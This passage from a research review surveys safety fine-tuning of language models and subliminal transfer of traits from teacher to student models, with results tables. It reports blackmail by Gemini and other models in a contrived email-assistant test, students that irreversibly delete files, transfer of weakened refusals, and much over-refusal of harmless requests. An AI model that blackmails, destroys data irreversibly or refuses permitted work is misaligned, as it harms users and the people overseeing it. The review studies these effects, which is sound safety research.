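Here $w$ denotes the current weights, $g$ the direction given by the scores, and $\alpha$ the step size. The $\lambda$ term pulls the weights back towards their starting values $w_0$ to protect the model's other abilities, and this pull is stronger when $\lambda$ is larger.

The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below the 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy on 200 maths problems barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe share fell only to 13.8%, which could be due to chance.

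These results come from one training run on one model. The same Claude model gave the rewards and judged the test, and the researchers had already checked earlier runs on the same 200 test prompts. They did not test separately for over-refusal. The method is promising for groups with very little data, but it has not yet been shown to work on a second model.

### How much of the closed method the open versions reproduce

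SafeChain uses no policies and no reinforcement learning, so it reproduces neither half of OpenAI's method. STAR-1 reproduces the supervised half fairly well. Its high safety scores show that this half alone can make a model much safer, but its over-refusal suggests that something was missing.

Work from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning can fill that gap. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 to decide when to look up a rule in a safety document. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4B model was 96.0% safe, with 16.3% over-refusal. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded both safe answers and help with harmless requests, raised safety to 98.9% and cut over-refusal to 6.0%, the same as before any safety training. The 8B and 14B models improved similarly. Skipping the supervised stage left models more than ten percentage points less safe, which agrees with OpenAI's account of what each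 stage contributes.

This model retrieves its rules, whereas o1 learned them in training. Of the four versions the researchers compared, the one that memorized the guidelines, which is closer to OpenAI's method, did worst on general reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues, like Pathmanathan and Huang, used a general safety classifier to supply the reward, whereas OpenAI used a reward model that was given the policies. Both of the studies that used a classifier also evaluated their results with it, which may have inflated those results.

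The supervised half also differs in the source of its reasoning traces. OpenAI's model learned from its own traces, so its gain could not come from imitating a safer model. STAR-1's students learned from R1's traces, so their gain may come partly from the recipe and partly from copying a safer teacher. The gpt-oss-20b experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon* is closer to the full procedure, because the model learned from traces it wrote itself and then went through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b for safety, so the experiment did not start from a model trained only to be helpful.

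## The same safety data applied to different base models

The 2023 safety examples lowered harmfulness about equally in LLaMA and Falcon, but neither model had previous safety training. Three studies from 2026 tested a wider range of models, from a Portuguese model that refused almost nothing to assistants that already refused most harmful requests. In all three studies, supervised fine-tuning on refusals made the models safer, but how much over-refusal came with it varied by model, as did the effect of DPO.

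### Five models and one set of Arabic data

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five assistants that can handle Arabic: the Arabic-centred ALLaM and Fanar, and the multilingual Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The researchers translated harmful prompts from an English dataset, paired them with refusals, and mixed in ordinary Arabic instructions.

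Two rates measure refusal on human-written Arabic prompts. B is the share of 10,823 harmless prompts that a model refuses, so it measures over-refusal. H is the share of 1,254 harmful prompts that it refuses. Annotators examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt and found that 25 were harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

| Model | B before | H before | B after SFT | H after SFT | B after DPO | H after DPO |
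|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% | 86.2% | 16.5% | 92.3% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% | 74.7% | 14.0% | 90.0% | 29.7% (estimate) | 97.5% (estimate) |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% | 79.6% | 22.0% | 92.8% | 31.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.5% | 71.1% | 22.6% | 92.8% | 17.9% | 86.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.3% | 69.9% | 18.6% | 92.4% | 13.7% | 89.5% |

Both Fanar values after DPO are estimates, because the researchers could not run this version of DPO on a comparable Fanar checkpoint. They took Fanar's measured result with an earlier set of preference pairs and added the median change between the two sets across the other four models.

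The H values after SFT are close partly because of how the researchers chose the training data. They tried several mixtures of ordinary examples and refusals on each model, and kept the one with the lowest B among those that reached an H of 90%. For four models this mixture had 5% refusals, but Fanar needed 20%.

With 5% refusals in the training mixture for every model, Llama, ALLaM and both Qwen models still ended up close together, with H between about 92% and 93.5%. Their scores had ranged from 69.9% to 86.2% before training, so training did bring them closer. Fanar reached only 79.0%. Over-refusal (B) varied more. The same mixture more than doubled B for Llama and both Qwen models, but lowered it slightly for ALLaM and from 28.8% to 8.6% for Fanar. ALLaM and Fanar had over-refused the most before training, so the ordinary examples had more to correct. The amount of training was not exactly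 equal across models, so small differences between their results mean little.

Training on refusals alone made all five models refuse most harmless prompts. ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused at least 96% of them after 320 examples, and the Qwen models refused more than 80% after 960.

The agreement between models also disappeared on harmful prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. The models with the selected mixtures refused between 35% and 89% of these prompts, depending on the model.

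### Similar models that DPO pushed apart

For the DPO stage, Zbib and colleagues used 10,000 pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer and 10,000 in which a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal. Llama and Qwen 3B had almost identical scores after SFT, but DPO raised Llama's refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests and lowered both rates for Qwen 3B. Both rates also fell for Qwen 7B.

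Repeating DPO with the data files in different orders changed these results by less than a point, so the direction of each change is probably not due to chance in a single run. DPO was less stable with the earlier set of pairs. One Llama run ended with a B of 29.5% and another with 74.8%.

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight in every model. The difference between the models must therefore come from how their parameters respond to the pairs, which refusal rates measured before training do not show. When Goodfire trained Llama and Olmo models on the Olmo 3 pairs, all of them refused less often, but those pairs mostly pushed the models in one direction. The Arabic pairs pushed them in two directions, so the models could differ more.

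Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, produced such a split on purpose. They trained copies of a partly pretrained Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters on another 500 million tokens, one copy on web text and another on safety-related text. Both then went through the same SFT and DPO. After SFT, the two models refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text model and by 24.0 in the safety-text model. The effect nearly vanished when the extra text made up a much smaller share of all pretraining, so it may not explain the gap between Llama and Qwen. But the experiment does show that models with equal refusal rates can differ in ways that appear only after further training.

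Qwen 2.5 7B changed in the same direction when it was trained on safety data in another language, Hausa, which is spoken across West Africa (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*). With 3,000 human-corrected examples, SFT raised over-refusal from 9.6% to 40.5%. DPO then lowered it to 11.0% but also made the refusals far less fluent. All five of the study's scores ended close to the original model's, so DPO may have undone most of the SFT. The refusal rate on harmful prompts does not show this because it was 100% at every stage. The original model's rate was that high mostly because it could not write coherent Hausa.

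### One multilingual dataset on Apertus, Llama and Olmo

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a much larger dataset from templates. A language model put labelled blanks in place of the words that made a request harmful, then translated the harmless sentence that remained. Filling the blanks in different ways produced both harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. The training data covers 44 languages.

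The researchers applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model. The data was nearly the same for all three. Apertus was trained on the full mixture of safety and general examples, while Llama and Olmo were trained on a sample of 400,000 with the same proportions. For DPO, each model generated its own candidate answers, so the preference pairs differed between models.

This table shows results on HarmBench requests and their harmless lookalikes, averaged over 60 languages, with 95% intervals in brackets:

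| Finished assistant | Stage | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Before | 10.3% (8.6–12.3) | 10.3% (8.1–12.8) |
| Apertus 8B | After SFT | 3.0% (2.4–3.8) | 13.4% (10.7–16.6) |
| Apertus 8B | After DPO | 1.4% (1.0–1.9) | 6.3% (4.6–8.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 15.9% (13.8–18.1) | 4.5% (3.6–5.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After SFT | 1.7% (1.3–2.1) | 14.1% (12.3–15.9) |
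| Llama 3.1 8B | After DPO | 2.0% (1.6–2.4) | 5.3% (4.5–6.3) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Before | 21.5% (19.5–23.5) | 2.7% (2.1–3.3) |
| Olmo 3 7B | After SFT | 4.3% (3.7–5.0) | 28.4% (26.0–30.9) |
| Olmo 3 7B | After DPO | 2.9% (2.3–3.5) | 19.8% (17.9–21.8) |

SFT cut the attack success rate by at least 70% in each model, and no model's before and after intervals overlap. In 16 languages absent from the training data, SFT and DPO together also lowered Olmo's attack success rate on translated requests from 15.1% to 3.3%, and the other two models improved similarly.

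The side effect was far larger for Olmo, whose over-refusal rose about tenfold. Llama and Olmo had the same SFT data and training software, so the gap most likely comes from the models themselves. On a second test set, Olmo's over-refusal rose again, from 3.1% to 20.2%, while Llama's hardly changed. Olmo's rate on the English HarmBench lookalikes stayed at 10.3%, so the increase came from other languages. Perhaps Olmo understands those languages less well and cannot easily tell the lookalikes from real attacks, but the study did not test this.

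Starting from an earlier version of the same model made little difference. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained the Apertus base model and a version that had been through only its developers' SFT. All three Apertus models ended with attack success rates of 1.3% to 1.5% and over-refusal rates of 4.9% to 7.7%. Two versions of Olmo also ended within half a percentage point of each other on both measures. The new training seems to have overwritten much of the developers' safety work, while the differences between model families remained.

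DPO lowered over-refusal in all three models, including Llama, whereas the Arabic preference pairs had raised it in an earlier Llama model. The mix of pairs may explain the difference. About 91% of the pairs for Apertus rewarded a helpful answer to a harmless request, compared with half of the Arabic pairs.

The absolute over-refusal rates are probably overestimates, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The two training stages together also lowered accuracy on a school maths test, from 84.0% to 68.5% for Llama, from 83.0% to 76.2% for Olmo and from 63.3% to 51.4% for Apertus.

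### Tülu 3's safety prompts in DeepSeek R1

Microsoft has also applied publicly available safety data to a much larger model, DeepSeek's full R1. It released the retrained version, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) state in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* that the training data included 110,000 examples from the three safety datasets in Tülu 3's SFT set. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *MAI-DS-R1*, R1 wrote new reasoning and answers for these prompts, so Microsoft reused only the prompts from Tülu 3.

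On 320 HarmBench requests, the attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 20.9% in the final answers and from 39.4% to 13.4% in the reasoning. Scores on general knowledge and maths barely changed. However, the published rates imply that about half of the improvement in the answers came from requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. On HarmBench's standard harmful requests, the rate fell from 25.8% to 12.6%.

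This is weaker evidence about the Tülu 3 data than a controlled comparison would be. Microsoft also trained the model on about 350,000 examples meant to make it answer questions on politically sensitive topics that R1 had avoided, and did not publish a version trained only on the safety examples. Microsoft reports no test of over-refusal.

### Three failed attempts at DPO in Portuguese

Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, built at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes its developers' three attempts to make it refuse harmful requests with DPO, none of which stopped it from complying. The first attempt, on an earlier generation of the model, used preference pairs that the model had not written itself. The second used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected answers. The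 third, on the current generation, used about 28,400 pairs from other projects.

The second attempt is the most puzzling. Accuracy on the training pairs was close to 100%, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests and complied with all four of the training prompts that the developers tried.

In DPO training, "accuracy" is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has gained more log-probability than the rejected one:

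$$
\Delta(y_w) > \Delta(y_l)
$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift relative to the reference model, as in the DPO loss. Comparing the two shifts ignores how probable either answer was to begin with. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the related point that a model can still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one after DPO.

In the published figures, the average margin was 1.03, the chosen answers contributed 0.85 of it, and $\beta$ was 0.1. The log-probability of a typical refusal had therefore risen by 0.85/0.1 = 8.5, which made the refusal about 4,900 times as probable as before. The log-probability of the harmful answer had fallen by 1.8, which made that answer about a sixth as probable.

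Suppose the refusal started with a probability of one in a trillion and the harmful answer with one in a million. These values are invented, but any particular long answer has a tiny probability. After training, the refusal has a probability of about 5 in a billion and the harmful answer about 165 in a billion. The pair counts as correct, although the harmful answer is still more than 30 times as probable as the refusal.

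The gain can also be spread across all the tokens in the refusal. If the refusal has 40 tokens, a total gain of 8.5 requires each token to become only about 24% more probable. A first token with a probability of 0.1% would rise to 0.12%, so the model would still almost always start with something else. During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the refusal, so it can get better at continuing refusals without becoming much more likely to start one.

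Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's strong tendency to comply and to too little data. The tendency is a plausible cause, but lack of data explains the third attempt less well. The second attempt ran for only 153 steps, so a longer run or a higher learning rate might have worked.

SFT succeeded where DPO had failed. If the model gives the opening word of a training response a probability of 0.1%, that word adds 6.9 to the SFT loss, so training keeps raising its probability. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests (interval 94.1–98.7%), compared with roughly 1–3% before. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests (5.8–14.3%).

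### Finding the right mixture for each model

The first version of this safety training made Manacá refuse half of the harmless test prompts, because only about 11% of the data consisted of general instructions. The developers then kept the 1,539 refusals fixed and varied the share of general data. The refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The model refused all harmful requests with up to 30% general data, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them with more. With one run per mixture and only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, the rise at 60% may be noise, but the earlier large drop is unlikely to be.

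Refusals made up 44% of Manacá's final mixture, about 10% of the multilingual one and 5% of the Arabic one for most models. Each mixture worked for the models it was designed for. The proportions probably differ largely because Manacá rarely refused at the start, while the five Arabic-capable assistants already refused at least 70% of harmful prompts. A mixture with 44% refusals would be a poor choice for Llama 3 8B, which already refused 36% of harmless Arabic prompts after training on a mixture with 30% refusals.

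Refusal examples carried over more reliably than any other part of the recipe, across several languages and models with 1.7 billion to 9 billion parameters. The best mixture and the amount of over-refusal both depended on the starting model. The effect of DPO depended on it most. The same Arabic preference pairs made one model more cautious and another less cautious, and DPO had no visible effect on a model that never refused before the training.

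## Behaviour passed from a teacher model to a student model

The STAR-1 students learned to refuse from a teacher's written refusals, which are visible in the training data. A student model can also pick up behaviours that do not appear in its training text. Developers usually try to prevent bad behaviours by finding and deleting examples of them in the data, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that this often fails. But a teacher's caution often does not transfer to the student when the data contain only harmless requests.

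### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a puzzling case that they called subliminal learning. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) to tell a model that it loved owls, then had this teacher write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, and it also developed a preference for owls.

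Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers on many subjects, became misaligned too. Transfer worked mainly when the teacher and student had the same initialization (starting weights), as two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B do but a Qwen and a Llama model do not.

### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose that teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output number changes when each weight changes. Imitation training tries to close this gap. If the loss is half the squared gap, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

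$$
\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta
$$

The dot product of this step with the teacher's change shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

$$
\delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0
$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompt. If $\delta$ came from a gradient step that made the word "owl" more probable, the student's step also makes "owl" more probable or leaves its probability unchanged. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) summarizes the theorem by Cloud and colleagues, who proved that from a shared initialization, a small enough imitation step on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's loss.

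In an invented model with two weights, the output on some number prompt changes by 2 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second. If the teacher's weights have changed by (0.3, −0.1), its output has risen by 0.5. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1) = (0.1, 0.05). The student's second weight has risen while the teacher's fell, but the dot product of the student's step and the teacher's change is 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025. This is positive, so overall the student has moved towards the teacher.

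If the student has different starting weights, the same outputs depend on its weights in a different way. Adding $\delta$ to those weights would not produce a love of owls, so the argument gives no reason to expect the student to develop one.

The proof covers a single small training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts over many steps, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It still recognized 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

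The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit reading on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity below 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a fairly simple mechanism for how language models pass on traits. An instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's number sequences teaches the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the sequences, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Models represent the same concept in different ways, which may be why the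 effect rarely transfers between them. Adding Olmo 3's own vectors to Olmo 3 made it worse at predicting number sequences from a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

### Transfer between unrelated models

Later work showed that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia, a family of small research models that includes versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. They compared each student with control students, trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal, in percentage points:

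| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the bottom row, far more students beat every control than expected by chance. The typical gain in that row is tiny, but a few students gained much more, including one that gained 61 points. When the teacher and student were different models, the largest gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

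The gap between same-model and other pairs depends on the training method. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from its text, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) also found that misalignment passed more strongly through a teacher's probabilities than through its text.

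Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal in how often the teacher used each number. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A filter that reads one example at a time cannot detect a pattern in these frequencies.

### Unsafe habits in harmless data

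A preference for owls is harmless, but weakened refusals can pass in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers to different degrees. Each teacher answered harmless prompts only, and the researchers trained copies of the original model on the answers. They then calculated what share of the damage had passed to the student:

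$$
\tau = \frac{\text{student's attack success rate} - \text{control student's}}{\text{teacher's attack success rate} - \text{intact teacher's}}
$$

The most heavily weakened Qwen 2.5 7B teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the intact model. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a control student trained on the intact model's answers. The ratio of the student's increase to the teacher's is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61. For Llama 2 7B, the highest ratio was 0.32, and students of less weakened teachers stayed safe. One such teacher complied with 45% of the requests and its student with 5%. The test used only 100 requests, so small differences are unreliable.

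A student model can also pick up its teacher's habits of action. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then wrote plans for tasks that required no deletion, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion before training the student on the rest. They tested the student on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in a simulated system where its actions took effect. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions.

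The size of the effect was unpredictable. In a simpler test where the model only chose an action, three training runs with the same recipe produced destructive choices in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The tendency also seemed to pass from Llama to Qwen 2.5 7B, where the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students was below the original Qwen.

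A judge model checked 1,200 plans that had passed the keyword filter and removed only one. The students trained on the rest were no safer. Dang and colleagues could not establish what passed the habit from teacher to students, but they suggest that the keyword filter may have conveyed information, because it had discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans and so changed which prompts remained.

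### Swapping the answers in Gemini's training data

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a study of traits that Gemini, Google's closed model, had acquired in normal development. The team had already found that two Gemini models behaved much the same on safety tests after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone as their released versions did. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from pretraining and SFT, which made the SFT data the natural place to look for causes.

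The team studied three traits. The first was blackmail in a contrived test, in which a model working as an email assistant discovers an affair it could use as leverage. The second was date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026. The third was negative emotion after a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong.

To test where a trait comes from, the team kept the prompts fixed and swapped the answers, because deleting examples of the trait also changes the mix of prompts. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times. One version learned from Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Other versions learned from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro or by two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

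Blackmail and date confusion depended on which model wrote the training answers. With the same base model and prompts, both behaviours persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and largely disappeared with the original Olmo answers. Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT data to the Olmo prompts, but it hardly depended on which model answered them. It may therefore come from something in the prompts of Gemini's own SFT data, or from answers that occur only on those prompts.

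The team then looked for the prompts responsible. In 540 of the 10,000, at least one of the two answers (Gemini's or Olmo's) involved role-play, and in 734 at least one mentioned a date. For blackmail, they treated the role-play prompts in four ways:

| Answers to the 540 role-play prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Blackmail in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
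| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Yes, almost as if nothing had been deleted |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo's | No |

The date prompts had the same effect on date confusion. Between 5% and 7% of the answers were therefore enough to cause or prevent each trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

Blackmail was also easier to cause than date confusion. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix increased blackmail, although at least one of the two models had refused each prompt. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to treat the test as role-play, and that a student that learns to role-play will therefore also blackmail.

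### The experiment repeated with open models

Outsiders cannot train Gemini's base model, but a replication with open-weight models followed in July 2026. The teacher for its blackmail test was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every trial. The student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been trained as an assistant. It learned from Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts of the kind in Olmo's SFT data.

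| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5 9B | 8.7% |

Deletion again did not help, but rewriting 4.2% of the answers removed most of the increase in blackmail. The student still blackmailed about four times as often as the Qwen model that wrote the new answers, which blackmailed in 2% of trials.

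Qwen3.5-9B-Base did not pick up blackmail from the same teacher, and its rate stayed at 0–1%. It did engage with the scenario, so it is unclear why it differed from Nemotron. With Gemma 3 27B as the teacher, the Qwen base model did become more prone to negative emotion, even after a judge model had filtered out answers that expressed any. Google DeepMind had found that the choice of teacher hardly affected this trait, but none of its teachers was a Gemma model.

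The replication also covered political censorship. Qwen3.5 9B denied about 44% of documented facts in a test on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, while the Llama 3.2 3B base model denied about 1%. After training on Qwen's answers, Llama denied about 35%, even though a classifier had removed the only four answers out of 20,000 that it flagged as sensitive for China.

Adding 660 prompts about China changed the denial rate much more than filtering did. The rate fell from over 30% to about 5% when Gemma 3 27B answered the prompts honestly, and rose to 48% when Qwen answered them. The added prompts must be about the right subject, so the developer has to know which habit to look for.

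### Why replacing answers works better than deleting them

Shared initialization is the weakest of the main explanations for these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, as did Gemma and Nemotron. Tang and colleagues showed that traits can still pass between models with different starting weights, but the typical gain in their small models was under one percentage point. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose by 21 points.

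Mild traces of the trait may also survive the filter. An answer with no blackmail in it can still be slightly dramatic, and thousands of such answers could have a combined effect. When Google DeepMind replaced a growing random share of Olmo's answers with Gemini's, date confusion increased smoothly, which fits this idea. But if traces were the whole explanation, stricter filtering should help. In the replication, removing almost twice as many answers lowered the student's average score for negative emotion only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale, a difference within the variation between runs. For traces to explain the transfer of censorship, they would have to be in answers unrelated to China.

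A third explanation is that the student infers a persona. Pretraining exposes a model to text by many kinds of writers, and fine-tuning then pushes it towards the kind who would have produced the training answers. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that training a model on an earlier model's outputs amounts to instructing it to be the same kind of entity. The student would then acquire the teacher's other habits, including ones absent from the training data.

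The best support comes from Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on a sample of its SFT data, then tried to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained such wording, but removing the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible did not reduce the habit. Training on coding problems alone also produced several of the habits, such as a liberal lean. The search methods did work in a simpler case. When Rosser and Lee mixed bad financial advice into harmless data, a judge model flagged nearly all of the bad advice, and removing the flagged data cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

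If the student infers a persona from the teacher's answers, that persona would survive deletion of the role-play prompts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a persona that blackmails and one that does not start with even odds, and each ordinary Gemini answer is 1.0005 times as likely under the first as under the second. After 9,460 such answers, the odds are $1.0005^{9460}$, or about 113 to 1 in favour of the blackmailing persona. Deleting the 540 role-play prompts leaves these odds unchanged. If another model answers those prompts instead, and each answer is 0.98 times as likely under the blackmailing persona as under the other, this multiplies the odds by $0.98^{540}$, which brings them to about 480 to 1 against the blackmailing persona.

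The same arithmetic would hold if each ordinary answer contained a mild trace of the trait and each new answer had the opposite effect. The swapping experiments therefore cannot show whether traces or personas explain the results.

A simple version of the persona explanation, in which Gemini's answers teach the student one general "Gemini character", is probably wrong. All three traits should then have passed together, but negative emotion behaved differently from the other two. A trait can also pass to a student that does not identify itself as its teacher. In the replication, removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the Qwen student from identifying itself as Gemma, but the student still expressed just as much negative emotion.

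### Whether safe behaviour passes too

Good behaviour can pass from teacher to student, as the honest answers about China show. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher can realign a misaligned student, and that aligned data on almost any one kind of task, such as giving medical advice or summarizing financial text, does the same. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, and its student chose them in 82.7% of trials where deletion was the right response, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The student may simply have imitated the reversible actions in its training data, since the filter removed only destructive ones.

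A student model does not necessarily copy all of its teacher's caution. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a safety teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The teacher's students became safer but did not over-refuse the same instructions.

In other cases the teacher's safety did not transfer to the student at all. *DART* (2026) reports that a student learned its teacher's reasoning about when to treat demographic groups differently, but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training students on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against this teacher only 3.1% of the time, but the students became less safe than before. The study suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small flaws, although training can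 also undo a student's own earlier safety training.

Refusal seems to depend on explicit examples more than other habits do. It was the only habit that Rosser and Lee could reliably reduce by filtering, and it did not increase when they trained the student on coding or reasoning problems alone. It returned when they supplemented the coding data with the documents most associated with refusal. A developer can reduce refusals by deleting examples of them, but training a student on a cautious teacher's answers to coding questions probably won't create them.

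### Refusals lost through harmless distillation

In practice, most students are assistants that already refuse harmful requests, and a developer distils a larger model into them to improve their general ability. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects existing refusals. They trained three small assistants on a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The loss gave equal weight to matching the reference answers and matching the probabilities of a larger assistant from the same family.

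The researchers ran the training with and without the chat format, the special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. They always tested in the chat format. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests:

| Student | SORRY-Bench: before | Trained without chat format | Trained with chat format | HarmBench: before | Trained without chat format | Trained with chat format |
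|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

With the chat format, every student became less safe on both tests. Leaving it out preserved the safety of Gemma and Qwen fairly well but gave smaller gains in following instructions.

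The teachers were probably not the main cause of the damage to Gemma and Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions in chat format, with no teacher, raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, about as much as distillation did. Llama's rate on HarmBench rose to only 22.5% without a teacher, so distillation seems to have added to the damage to Llama.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their figures for Gemma do not fit that conclusion well. When only the student used the chat format, its rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3%, slightly lower than when neither model used it. The large loss appeared only when both models used it. Perhaps a mismatch between the two formats makes the student imitate the teacher less closely.

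The loss can be much greater when distillation turns an assistant into a reasoning model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with matched ordinary assistants. The assistants gave no harmful response to 80% of adversarial prompts, compared with 20% for the reasoning models. The teachers were chosen for reasoning ability, so the comparison does not show the effect of a teacher chosen for safety.

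Training on a model's own answers seems to do less damage. In König and colleagues' experiments, attack success rates for control students, which learned from an intact copy of themselves, rose only from 1% to 2% for Llama 2 and from 4% to 6% for Qwen 2.5. However, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B could become misaligned after repeated training on their own answers to harmless prompts. The researchers selected the prompts to produce this effect, so the result does not show how often it would happen by accident.

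## Whether fine-tuned descendants keep their parent's safety

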